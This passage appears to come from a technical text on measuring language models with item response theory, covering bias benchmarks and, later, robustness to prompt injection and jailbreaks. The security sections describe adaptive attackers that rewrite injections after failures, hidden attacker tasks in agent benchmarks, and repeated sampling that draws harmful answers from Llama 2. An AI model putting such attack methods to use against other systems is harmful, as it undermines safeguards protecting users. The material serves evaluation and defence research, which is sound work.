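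*Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (2025) describes how BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social stereotypes, links four items instead of two. Suppose an older and a younger employee attend a software course. One item asks who struggled and another asks who did well, and the right answer to both is "unknown". The other two items add a sentence that provides the answer, such as one saying that the younger employee struggled. These two items catch a model that answers "unknown" to everything. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) points out that CrowS-Pairs and a similar benchmark, StereoSet, have no built-in way to test how a model handles ambiguity.

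Pairs are expensive to measure because only those with different outcomes say anything about bias. Suppose a model assesses 100 loan applications, each in a man's name and in a woman's. It rejects only the woman's version of eight and only the man's version of three. The gap is 5 percentage points, and its standard error is

√((0.08 + 0.03 − 0.05²) / 100) = 0.033

or 3.3 points, so the gap could easily be chance, even after 200 responses.

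Item response theory doesn't avoid this cost. Say a model's trait is θ + δ/2 on items about one group and θ − δ/2 on items about another, so that δ is the bias. If n responses, split equally between the groups, each carry information I, the standard errors are

1/√(nI) for θ, and 2/√(nI) for δ

Measuring the gap as precisely as the average takes four times as many responses. The program also has to choose the two versions of an item together. If it picks items individually by their information about θ, it may use one version and never the other, leaving nothing to compare.

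### How opposite biases cancel

Bias can run in either direction. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) uses a score that is 0 when a model gives as many stereotyped as anti-stereotyped answers and 1 when all its answers go the same way:

bias score = |0.5 − stereotyped / (stereotyped + anti-stereotyped)| / 0.5

Consider a model that favors the stereotype on gender items and does the opposite on religion items:

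| Items about | Stereotyped answers | Anti-stereotyped answers | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 90 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Religion | 10 | 90 | 0.8 |
| Both together | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The model is strongly biased on both subjects, yet its combined score is perfect.

Calculating the score for each group separately prevents this but would make every model look more biased on a short test than on a long one. The formula discards the sign, so random variation can only push the score up. A model that picks between the two answers by coin toss gets an average score of about 0.08 with 100 items and 0.25 with ten. The effect would be largest for the groups with the fewest items.

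It is better to keep the direction of the bias in the score. The tester can score a stereotyped answer as 1 and an anti-stereotyped one as 0, then fit a 2PL to each group's items. The trait is then the language model's lean toward or away from stereotypes, and its best value is in the middle. An adaptive test can estimate this lean like any other trait, and the tester needs to turn it into a judgment about fairness only in the final report.

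### How selection can skip a group

A model may also be fair to one group and unfair to another. Van der Wal and colleagues leave open whether even gender bias has a single cause or several independent ones, and cite studies in which some bias measures correlated little or not at all. If biases toward different groups are independent, a single "bias" trait would mostly reflect the model's bias toward whichever group has the most items.

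Suppose a bank has 80 items about gender and 20 about disability, and the two biases are nearly unrelated. The fitted trait will be close to gender bias because the gender items dominate the data. Answers to the disability items depend little on that trait, so those items get low discriminations, say 0.6 compared with 1.5 for the gender items. A disability item's information is then at most 0.6²/4 = 0.09, while a gender item whose difficulty is two units from the model's estimated trait level still has 0.10. A 40-item adaptive test may therefore contain only gender items, and a model that stereotypes disabled people in 60% of its answers could get a high score with a small standard error.

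Category quotas alone don't solve this, so a tester who wants to report on both groups has to calibrate a separate trait for each.

### Item response models for bias

In *fl-IRT-ing with Psychometrics to Improve NLP Bias Measurement* (2024), Bachmann and colleagues argue for applying item response theory to bias benchmarks in general. An item's discrimination measures how well it separates highly biased models from less biased ones. The items' difficulties show whether a benchmark can detect subtle bias or only severe bias, so its makers can tell which items to rework or delete. Bachmann and colleagues also argue that a trait estimate is better than the share of biased answers because it accounts for which items produced those answers.

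The argument about finding gaps in a benchmark is convincing. Deleting items with low discrimination is riskier, because it would remove every disability item in the example above.

*Fairness Evaluation with Item Response Theory* (Xu et al., 2024) describes Fair-IRT, a method that treats predictive models as the test-takers and individual people as the items. For each person, it flips a sensitive attribute such as sex and records how much the prediction changes. If a bank's model gives an applicant a 70% chance of repaying as a man and 60% as a woman, the change is 10 percentage points. The method uses the absolute difference, so the result would be the same if the two figures were swapped.

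Each item in Fair-IRT is a person, so the item parameters describe people. A negative discrimination parameter means that the models that are fairer overall treat that person less fairly than the other models do. An average would hide such people, and routine screening of the item bank would delete them as faulty items. Fair-IRT only works if the models differ in fairness, and Xu and colleagues applied it to classifiers and regression models, not to language models. The design would also apply to prompts such as job applications, with each applicant as an item.

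### Refusals in a test of political leaning

Political leaning can also go in two directions, and many models decline to answer political questions. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025), Wachter, Radloff and colleagues handle this in two stages, much as a hallucination test can separate a model's readiness to answer from the reliability of its answers.

Researchers wrote 105 statements about economic and social issues in the United States and collected free-text responses to them from six models. Two were ordinary versions of ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama 3.2 1B, and the other four were copies they had trained to sound liberal or conservative. Another language model classified each response as strong agreement, agreement, disagreement, strong disagreement or a refusal to take a position.

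A 2PL then predicts whether a model refuses. For the remaining responses, the researchers used the generalized partial credit model, which handles ordered answers. It applies the familiar curve to each pair of neighboring answers, so that the chance of the higher of the two is

σ(a(θ − bⱼ))

where bⱼ is the threshold between them. Take a conservative statement with a = 1 and thresholds at −1, 0 and 1. A model with θ = 0 agrees or disagrees mildly 37% of the time each and strongly 13% of the time each. At θ = 1, mild and strong agreement each have a probability of 41%.

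The refusal rates differed enormously. The last column converts them into answers per run through the 105 statements.

| Model | Refusals | Answers per run |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 92.6% | 8 |
| Liberal copy | 0.4% | 105 |
| Conservative copy | 1.7% | 103 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.0% | 47 |
| Liberal copy | 3.5% | 101 |
| Conservative copy | 12.6% | 92 |

Wachter and colleagues conclude that ordinary models avoid politics more than they take sides, and that earlier studies exaggerated their bias by forcing them to choose. The refusal rates support the claim about avoidance. The evidence that the answers are balanced is weaker, at least for ChatGPT, because it comes from about eight answers per run, all to statements the model was willing to discuss. A model that disagrees with conservative statements but refuses to comment on liberal ones is also biased, and comparing refusal rates on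 mirrored statements would reveal this.

A more basic weakness of the calibration is that it has only six test-takers, four of them built to be partisan. The researchers ran each model 105 times to get 630 responses per statement, following a rule of thumb of five test-takers per item, but repeated runs add no new test-takers. The study's discriminations probably show which statements separate these particular models. Wachter and colleagues call the study a pilot.

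### When an item favors one family of models

If a company trains its models on BBQ's templates, they will do better on those items than equally fair models from other companies. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning, which occurs when test-takers with the same level of a trait have different chances of answering an item correctly because they belong to different groups. The groups here are families of models, not the people mentioned in the prompts.

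In the 2PL, the item has a different difficulty for each model family. At a = 1 and θ = b, a model has a 50% chance of giving the fair answer. If the item is 1.14 units easier for another family, an equally fair model from that family has a 76% chance. If half the items in a short test have this shift, the second model's θ will be estimated about 0.6 too high. In an adaptive test, this error can also differ between two models from the same family, because they get different items.

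*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) states the general principle, called measurement invariance, that scores from two populations are comparable only if the items measure the same thing in both. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found large violations with language models when it compared English items with their versions in other languages. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, 48% of the items on average worked significantly differently from the English ones, and the mean shift in difficulty was 1.14. On MMLU the figures were 32% and 1.50. Averaged over both benchmarks, the shifts changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points. These results compare languages on ability items, so they show how large the effect can get, but not how large it is between families on bias items.

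To check an item, the tester compares how often it is passed by models from two families that have similar results on the rest of the bank. This takes many models. If eight of ten models in one family pass and four of ten in the other, the gap of 40 percentage points has a standard error of 20, so it is barely significant. In a bank of 500 items, about 25 would show a gap that significant by chance.

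The check also needs some items that work the same way for both families, to serve as a fixed reference. If a company's training makes every item in the bank one unit easier, no item stands out, and the responses look exactly as they would if the company's models were really fairer. Only new items in a different format can distinguish the two cases.

### Agreeing with everything

Bias tests often ask whether a model agrees with a statement, a format that comes from personality questionnaires. In June 2026, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff showed in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* that this format can be misleading. They compared 56 models with large samples of people on 29 scales and tasks that measure personality and attitudes to risk.

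Their method depends on reverse-keyed items, where agreement points to the opposite end of the trait. "I worry about things" is a forward-keyed item for neuroticism and "I keep my cool" is a reverse-keyed one. They model a response as

x = m + k(θ − m) + u + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the answer scale, and k is 1 for forward-keyed items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones. The term u is the response bias, a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale regardless of the statement.

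On a scale from 1 to 5, a model with an average trait (θ = 3) and a response bias of u = 1 answers 4 to both statements. It therefore looks anxious on the forward-keyed item and calm on the reverse-keyed one. The midpoint plus half the difference between the two answers is 3 + 0 = 3, which is the correct trait. The average of the two answers minus the midpoint is 4 − 3 = 1, which is the response bias.

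A real trait makes the average answers to forward- and reverse-keyed items correlate negatively across test-takers, while response bias makes them correlate positively. For the five personality traits, the correlations ranged from −0.82 to −0.69 in people and from 0.61 to 0.81 in language models. Response bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the systematic variation, where ρ is the correlation, which gives 9% to 16% among people and 81% to 90% among models.

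High reliability does not show that a scale measures a real trait in a model. On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models answered so consistently that psychologists would normally infer a real trait, but on balanced scales the consistency fell to about zero. The share of reverse-keyed items in a scale had a correlation of −0.95 with the scale's apparent consistency. The most capable models had less response bias than the others but still more than the average person.

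The 81% to 90% refers to differences between models. The models might all have similar personalities, which would leave response bias as the main difference between them. But calibration uses only differences between models, so response bias damages a test equally either way.

An adaptive test can worsen the distortion caused by models' tendency to agree. Suppose a bank has 80 statements for which agreement is the biased response and 20 for which it is the fair one. A model that agrees with everything fails the 80 and passes the 20. If models differ mainly in how readily they agree, the fitted trait will reflect that tendency, and the 20 balancing statements will get negative discriminations. Routine screening then removes those 20 as faulty, leaving a test whose fairness score is a very precise measure of how readily a model agrees.

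A tester can prevent this by writing equal numbers of both kinds of statement, selecting them in pairs and scoring the difference within each pair. Meyer and colleagues found the same problem in tasks where a model chooses between option A and option B, so the biased option also has to switch between A and B. They suggest reversing the answer scale on half the items as a fix that takes less work, but did not test it. Their study covers personality and risk, so the share of scores on stereotype tests that comes from response bias is still unknown.

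### GETA and its generated items

GETA (Generative Evolving Testing of Values) is an adaptive test of bias introduced in *Raising the Bar* by Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2025). It combines an item response model with a language model that writes new items at a chosen difficulty. The test started from 15,000 existing items, 5,000 each for social bias, ethics and toxicity. The bias items came from BBQ, CrowS-Pairs and a collection of Reddit posts.

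The system has three parts. A small neural network estimates a model's trait from its responses, and another estimates an item's difficulty and discrimination from the responses of all the models. The third part, a version of Llama-3-8B, receives a difficulty and a discrimination and writes a matching item. Training adjusts all three to maximize

E[log p(y | θ, a, b)] + E[log p(x | a, b)] − KL(a, b) − E[KL(θ)]

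where y stands for the responses and x for the text of the items. The first term rewards parameters that predict the responses through the 2PL, and the second rewards a generator that can reproduce each item from its parameters. The KL terms penalize estimates that stray far from a standard normal prior. This is variational fitting, which gives each trait and item parameter a range of plausible values instead of a single best one. The priors matter a great deal here, because Jiang and colleagues had only eight models.

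Each test begins with 50 existing items of medium difficulty. Then the program repeats these steps ten times:

1. It sets the target difficulty to the model's current θ and picks a fairly high discrimination.
2. The generator writes 100 new items for that target.
3. All eight models answer every new item four times, and the program estimates the items' real parameters.
4. The ten items closest to the target go into the test and update θ.
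5. Items that missed the target by a wide margin become training material for the generator.

The final estimate uses 50 + 10 × 10 = 150 items. In one example, difficulties of 1.51 and 1.41 would have matched the program's estimates for GPT-3.5, but the items it displayed next had difficulties of 1.28 and 1.01, so even the selected items can be noticeably too easy.

An item is difficult here only in the sense that the models tend to fail it. One of the hardest toxicity items asked for help growing cannabis at home in a place where this is illegal. Most people would see the problem at once, but seven of the eight models gave instructions.

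The figure of 150 items excludes most of the items and responses GETA needs. For one type of value, GETA generates 100 items for each of eight models in each of ten steps, or 8,000 new items in total. Having all eight models answer each item four times takes 256,000 responses, compared with 160,000 for the original 5,000 items. GETA produces fresh, well-targeted items, but as Jiang and colleagues ran it, it doesn't reduce the number of responses needed.

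### What GETA counts as bias

A typical bias item in GETA asks whether "black" or "white" better fits a gap in a sentence about loud girls. Either choice counts as biased, so the model passes only by declining to choose. A model that picks each group half the time therefore fails every item, but it would be perfectly fair by a score that compares stereotyped with anti-stereotyped answers, because its opposite choices would cancel out. However, GETA's scoring doesn't record which group a model picks more often.

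The scoring may therefore measure how readily a model follows an instruction to choose. Jiang and colleagues suggest this explains why 81% of LLaMA-2-70B's responses were biased, compared with 40% for the smaller LLaMA-2-7B. They also left out the BBQ items whose text gives enough information to answer the question, so the test can't distinguish a careful model from one that never commits to an answer.

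The table compares GETA's results with those from all the original items. In each column, the best of the eight models scores 1 and the worst scores 0, so a 0 does not mean that a model always fails.

| Model | Bias, all items | Bias, GETA | Ethics, all items | Ethics, GETA | Toxicity, all items | Toxicity, GETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
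| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Orca-2-13B | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

The two sets of scores correlate at 0.84 for ethics, 0.47 for toxicity and only 0.14 for bias. LLaMA-2-7B goes from last to first on bias, and removing it, one of only eight models, would raise the bias correlation to 0.62.

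### Is GETA more accurate?

To find out which method to trust, Jiang and colleagues correlated the scores with three outside measures: two public safety leaderboards, new items from GETA's own generator that other language models had reworded, and datasets in different formats. They also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed.

| Version | Leaderboards | Generated items | Other datasets | Average |
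|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GETA | 0.890 | 0.944 | 0.793 | 0.875 |
| No generator | 0.864 | 0.878 | 0.834 | 0.859 |
| No generator or variational fitting | 0.643 | 0.847 | 0.786 | 0.759 |
| No variational fitting | 0.431 | 0.527 | 0.505 | 0.488 |

Most of the improvement comes from the fitting method. Adding variational fitting to an ordinary adaptive test raises the average from 0.759 to 0.859, and adding the generator raises it by another 0.017. On the other datasets, the version without the generator does better. With ordinary fitting, the generator makes the results much worse, probably because it learns from badly estimated item parameters.

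Even the larger difference is uncertain. With eight models, a single correlation of 0.875 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.44 to 0.98, and one of 0.759 has an interval from about 0.12 to 0.95. The figures in the table are less uncertain than these intervals suggest, because they average several correlations and every version was tested on the same models. But the same eight models enter every correlation, so averaging helps less than it seems to. A difference of 0.017 is far too small to attribute any benefit to the generator.

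The correlations may also be lower than they look. In a chart in the paper, they are scaled to run from 0 to 1. If the table uses the same scale, and the scaling is (r + 1)/2, the ordinary correlations are 0.75 for the full system, 0.72 without the generator and 0.52 without both, and the 0.488 means almost no correlation.

Jiang and colleagues repeated the bias test with six models and with four, and took the fact that the correlations stayed high as a sign of stability. With four models, the correlation with the leaderboards was 0.88, but its 95% interval runs from −0.51 to nearly 1. Four models are therefore too few to reveal much about the test's accuracy.

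The outside measures also have faults. GETA's highest correlation is with items from its own generator, which reflect the same assumptions about what a bias item looks like. One of the leaderboards used for bias asks models whether they agree with stereotyped statements, so it may partly measure response bias.

Jiang and colleagues compared GETA with the full collection and two other adaptive methods, but not with a random baseline of 150 items from the same collection. A tester who wants to build on this work could start with the version that has variational fitting and a fixed bank. It was about as accurate as the full system, and because its bank is fixed, testing a new model would not require other models to calibrate new items. Adding a baseline of 150 random items, with the same fitting method, would show how much the adaptive selection contributes.

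## Measuring security and robustness to adversarial inputs

GETA generates new items to match a chosen difficulty. An attacker also writes new inputs, but to make one particular model fail. Security researchers call such an attacker "adaptive", which is easy to confuse with the "adaptive" in adaptive testing.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

In an adaptive test, a program picks the next attack from a bank of known attacks with calibrated difficulties. An adaptive attacker writes an input and revises it based on the model's responses until the attack succeeds.

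*BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injections hidden in web pages, includes an automated attacker of this kind. The attacker first tries the injection already on the page. If that fails, it uses a language model to rewrite the injection based on the target's response, resets the test environment and tries again. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), the attackers were people competing to hijack an email assistant. They could see whether each attempt had worked, and the organizers strengthened the defenses between the two phases. The competition produced 208,095 different attacks, according to *The Devil is in the Context* (2026).

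A test drawn from a bank can't predict how a model will fare against attackers who look for its particular weak spots. Every model has weak spots that the 2PL leaves out, and their effects mostly average out over the items in a test.

Suppose the 2PL gives an exponent of 3 for one kind of attack, so the model should resist it 95% of the time. Each new variant of the attack shifts the exponent by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. Among 1,000 variants, the most effective will typically lower the exponent by about 3.2, and the model will resist that variant only 45% of the time. The model could therefore be easy to break even if the estimate of θ were exact.

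*AutoPI* (2026) notes that most published success rates for prompt injection still come from fixed sets of attacks, and that adaptive attackers have repeatedly overturned such results. *The Devil is in the Context* points out that one benchmark covers only part of the range of known attacks. An adaptive test is still useful for checking whether a new version of a model is more vulnerable to old attacks than the previous one. It could also find the known attacks that come closest to succeeding, which would be good starting points for an attacker.

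### Resistance as a latent trait

Stanford AIMS Lab applies the 2PL to attacks without changing the formula:

P(resist) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's resistance and b is the strength of the attack.

Resistance may have little to do with ordinary accuracy, so the chapter also gives a model with two traits:

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)

θ₁ is ordinary accuracy, θ₂ is resistance, and d sets how hard the item is overall. On an ordinary question, a₁ is large and a₂ is close to zero. On an attack, a₂ is large and a₁ is small or moderate.

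Take an attack with a₁ = 0.5, a₂ = 2 and d = 1, and an ordinary question with a₁ = 2, a₂ = 0 and d = 1. The table shows how two language models would do:

| Model | Resists the attack | Answers the question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, average resistance (θ₁ = 2, θ₂ = 0) | 50% | 95% | 73% |
| Average accuracy, more resistant (θ₁ = 0, θ₂ = 1) | 73% | 27% | 50% |

The average favors the model that is easier to attack, so a benchmark that mixes both kinds of item should report two scores.

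How closely the two traits are related in real models is an open question. The chapter illustrates a weak correlation with simulated data, where the person writing the simulation chooses the correlation. It also cites 2019 work by Zellers and colleagues, but they selected hard questions that the models of the time got wrong, not attacks.

The relationship could even be negative for some attacks. A model has to understand a request in code or in a rare language before it can comply, so a more able model may be more vulnerable. A tester should therefore let a₁ fall below zero when fitting the statistical model.

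### A third to a half as many items?

Stanford AIMS Lab states that adaptive testing with attacks can match the precision of a fixed test using roughly one-third to one-half as many items. Its chapter takes this figure from ordinary adaptive testing. The chapter contains no attack data and leaves the comparison between adaptive and random attacks as an exercise with simulated models.

The book also simulates ordinary adaptive testing, but that simulation can't support the figure either. As printed in Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science*, it uses a bank of 50 items with a discrimination of 1. Each test stops at 30 items, or earlier if it reaches a reliability of 0.95. With the prior used there,

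reliability = I / (1 + I)

where I is the total information. An item with a discrimination of 1 gives at most 0.25, so 30 items give at most 7.5, and the reliability can't exceed 0.88. Both the adaptive and the random tests therefore run to 30 items, and no saving can appear. Reaching 0.95 would take at least 76 items, more than the bank contains.

The same setup allows a rough estimate of the saving. Item difficulties follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. For a model at θ = 0, a random item gives 0.18 units of information on average and a perfectly matched one gives 0.25, so an adaptive test needs at least 71% as many items as a random one. For a model at θ = 2, a random item gives only 0.12, and the figure falls to 47%. With equal discriminations, halving the test is realistic only for models far from the average difficulty of the bank. Discriminations that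 vary widely would increase the saving, if the tester can estimate them well.

Nobody appears to have tested the claim on real attacks. The closest evidence comes from benchmarks of direct harmful requests, such as HarmBench, where adaptive selection reduced the number of items needed by between zero and a little over half compared with random selection.

### When attack success rates are comparable

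Most security studies report an attack success rate instead of estimating a trait. This rate is usually the share of harmful goals achieved, not the share of attacks that work. A study may count a goal as achieved if any one of many attempts succeeds.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing such rates. Both rates must estimate the same kind of quantity, with the same goals, definition of success and rule for counting tries. The judge's error rates must also be the same for both.

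Their main example concerns two attacks on Llama 2 13B. One samples responses under many settings, and the other optimizes a string of characters appended to the prompt. The paper that introduced the first attack reported success rates of 89% for it and 31% for the other, and concluded that the first was more effective. But the first attack sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per goal, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while the other attack got only one response per goal.

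If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, this is 1 − 0.99³⁹² = 0.98. An attack that works once in a hundred tries would therefore score 98% if it were given 392 tries and 1% if it were given one, so the reported 89% and 31% don't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest making the comparison fairer by giving the second attack 392 tries as well, using strings it had produced along the way.

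Repeating a prompt unchanged is a surprisingly strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B each of the 160 prompts they had reviewed for harmfulness 50 times, at a setting that makes responses highly random. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response was judged harmful. In an earlier study with the same prompts, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% with about as many tries, and most stayed below 60%. The studies did not use identical judges, and some of the prompts are harmless, so 83% overstates the danger. The result still suggests that a new attack should have to beat plain repetition.

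*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of responses each attack can use may reverse their ranking. The paper compares an attack that rewrites the request with one that wraps it in a fictional story. On Vicuna-7B, rewriting led by 32 percentage points when it could use up to 25 responses per request and the story attack had one. When each could use up to five, rewriting trailed by 50 points. Nguyen and colleagues had also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses may not account for the whole reversal.

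They also sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B. With one response each, none succeeded. With 100 responses each, half of the requests succeeded according to a judge model, and all succeeded according to a search for refusal phrases. More responses also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 100.

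### How vulnerability is spread over prompts

The formula for K tries assumes that every prompt has the same chance of success, which is rarely true. The three models in the table all have a 1% success rate with one try. In the first, every prompt has a 1% chance. In the second, most prompts have a chance close to zero and a few have a much higher one. In the third, one prompt in 100 always works and the others never do.

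| Tries per prompt | Equal chances | Uneven chances | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 26% | 1% |
| 392 | 98% | 55% | 1% |

A single-try test doesn't distinguish these models, even though a persistent attacker would get almost everything from the first and almost nothing from the third.

The middle column uses a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters 0.3 and 29.7. The first parameter, α, controls how many prompts have a chance near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, use this kind of reasoning to explain a puzzle. The chance that a given prompt holds out shrinks exponentially with the number of tries, but earlier studies had found that the average over many prompts follows a much slower power law:

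−log(success rate after K tries) ∝ K^(−α)

Attacks succeed on the easy prompts within the first few tries, and the average then depends on the harder ones. When K is large, the left side is close to the share of prompts on which no try has succeeded. With α = 0.3, making ten times as many tries halves that share.

This also helps explain a result from Chouldechova and colleagues. When they made Llama 2's responses more random, the success rate with a single try stayed near 20% except at the most extreme settings, but the success rate with 49 tries rose. Many prompts had gone from almost no chance of success to a small one.

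A tester can fit such a distribution to the results and predict the success rate for more tries than the test included. The prediction depends mostly on the prompts least likely to succeed, which a short test measures worst. A prompt with a one in 1,000 chance of success per try will show no success in 50 tries 95% of the time.

### Recording tries in the item bank

Item parameters estimated from a single try don't hold when an attacker gets several, and the shift can be large. A model has a 50% chance of resisting 50 independent tries only if it resists each one with probability 0.986. On an item with a discrimination of 1, this requires a trait level 4.3 units higher than a 50% chance of resisting one try.

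It is safest to record the number of tries and the number of successes for each model and item. A tester can use these counts to estimate the chance of success per try and to work out the result under other rules. A record of "broken within 50 tries" doesn't show whether the model was broken once or 40 times. The 2PL can use the counts directly, just as it can use scores between pass and fail. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding tasks with repeated attempts. But ten tries at one item provide less information about the trait than tries at ten different items, because a weak spot peculiar to that model and that item affects all ten tries.

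The record must also include the sampling settings and the stopping rule. If the program stops at the first success, the bank must record which try succeeded. The tester should also note whether each try repeated the same input or revised it after a failure. The formula for K tries assumes that the chance of success stays the same from one try to the next, so it covers repeats but not an attacker who learns.

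### Rewording the question

Robustness also covers changes that nobody intended as an attack, such as a different phrasing of the same question. Stanford AIMS Lab calls a model robust on an item if it responds correctly under every change that preserves the meaning. No test can try every change, so testers use a list of phrasings and treat the question and the phrasing as separate sources of variation.

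Using a single phrasing can spoil an otherwise large test. Suppose scores vary between phrasings with a standard deviation of 5 points, and individual responses vary by 40. With 1,000 questions in one phrasing, the standard error is

√(5² + 40²/1000) = 5.2 points

Spreading the same 1,000 questions over ten phrasings reduces it to

√(5²/10 + 40²/1000) = 2.0 points

The second test costs no more than the first.

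Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, went further and estimated the score for every phrasing from a small sample of responses. Their method, PromptEval, applies item response theory within a single language model. The phrasings take the place of the test-takers:

P(correct) = σ(θᵢ − βⱼ)

θᵢ measures how well phrasing i works for this language model, and βⱼ is the difficulty of question j. More elaborate versions predict θᵢ from the text of the phrasing. The program always picks the phrasing with the fewest responses so far, pairs it with one of the least-used questions, and fits the curves to the results. It then fills in the missing responses with the model's predictions, as p-IRT does, and lists the estimated scores from the worst phrasing to the best.

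Maia Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval on three ability benchmarks with budgets of 200 to 1,600 responses per task, where 200 responses were about 1% of all the combinations of question and phrasing. Its errors were clearly smaller than those from averaging the observed responses for each phrasing. Most versions estimated the median score accurately with 200 responses, but usually needed more to estimate the scores of the best and worst phrasings. On MMLU, twice as many responses as an ordinary single-phrasing test uses were enough to estimate the spread of scores over 100 phrasings. The worst phrasings matter most for robustness, so a safety tester should plan for the larger budgets.

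Across 15 models on MMLU, scores within a subject typically differed by about 10 points between the best and worst phrasing, but the best phrasings differed from model to model. A tester therefore can't assume that the phrasings hardest for old models will also be hardest for a new one.

PromptEval measures how much a model's scores vary across phrasings, which is slightly different from how consistently it answers each question. If a model answers 100 questions in two phrasings, it could get only the first 50 right in one phrasing and only the last 50 right in the other. Both phrasings would score 50%, so the scores would have no spread, even though whether the model is right changes on every question. A tester can detect this only by asking the same question in at least two phrasings. PromptEval's sampling avoids such repeats for as long as it can, so 200 responses to a task with more than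 200 questions would include none. The score for each phrasing and the share of answers that change are both worth reporting, but they need different samples.

### When one item is a long task

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Test items for agents are expensive to run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median cost of $163 for a set of 50 programming tasks, and $2,829 for the most expensive run of a benchmark of everyday assistance. Results depend on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and controls how it works.

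Ndzomga proposes a static subset made up of the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. The information P(1 − P) is 0.21 at the edges of this band, against a maximum of 0.25. The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks. An eighth had only four tasks in the band, too few to use. The best selection methods recovered rankings with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 under several ways of separating old agents from new ones. They were less reliable for scores, explaining 90% of the variance in the easiest comparison but only 65% with an unfamiliar scaffold and 54% with random splits.

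The filter would have a serious flaw if applied to attacks, because it would exclude those that defeat every agent. These attacks fall outside the band and don't help to rank the agents, but developers need to know about them first.

Ge and colleagues tested adaptive selection on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real projects. They estimate separate abilities for the model and the scaffold, then add them to get a starting estimate for any new agent that combines a model and a scaffold they have already seen. For 30 such agents, the average error in θ was 0.79 before the first task. Random selection without this starting estimate needed about ten tasks to reach the same error, and the methods had converged by about 40 tasks.

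Most of that early lead comes from the starting estimate rather than the choice of tasks, and it saves little money. Ge and colleagues put the cost of a full run of the benchmark's 500 tasks at $350 to $500, so ten tasks cost at most $10. At Ndzomga's median price of $3.26 per task, ten tasks would cost about $33.

Long tasks vary greatly in price, so a program can also compare items by information per dollar. An item with an information of 0.5 that costs $5 gives 0.1 per dollar, while one with 0.2 that costs 50 cents gives 0.4. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that considering cost when choosing items cut token costs about tenfold while giving good estimates of ability.

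All these results measure what agents can do rather than how well they resist attacks. No published study seems to have calibrated a bank of prompt injections and compared adaptive or shortened tests with random ones, so it is unknown how much testing, if any, these methods would save.

Such a study would have to account for how items in injection benchmarks are constructed. As *AutoPI* describes, an item usually pairs a user's task with an attacker's hidden task, and a program checks whether the attacker's goal was met. Ten user tasks and ten injections make 100 items, but they contain only ten different injections, so the items are not independent. The study could borrow PromptEval's approach and give the user task and the injection separate difficulties.

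An agent can also pass because it is incompetent. Suppose a weak agent obeys 60% of injections but completes the attacker's task in only 20% of those cases. The attack success rate is 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%. A stronger agent obeys only 20% of injections but completes the task in 90% of those cases, for a rate of 18%. The weak agent looks safer, although it obeys three times as often and would become dangerous if given a better model. Evaluators could detect this by recording separately whether the agent began to follow the injection and whether it finished the task, much as hallucination tests can separate false answers from refusals.

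Testers without a calibrated item bank can still save money by stopping early. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes that calibrated banks may not exist for safety-critical tasks, and proposes rules for deciding during a run whether an item or group of items has enough data. These rules require no item parameters. When testing agents, a tester could stop repeating an injection that has succeeded in nine of ten tries and spend the money on repeating one that has succeeded once.

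## Keeping the test valid as models change

A tester may calibrate an item bank in January and use it on newer models in December. The old difficulties and discriminations may no longer apply, because they depend on the models used for calibration as well as on the items.

### How item parameters depend on the models

Part of this dependence is harmless. The calibration models set the zero and the unit of the scale, and a new group simply shifts and stretches it. Suppose a new group of models has an average of m and a standard deviation of s on the old scale. Recalibrating on that group gives

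θ′ = (θ − m)/s, b′ = (b − m)/s, a′ = s·a

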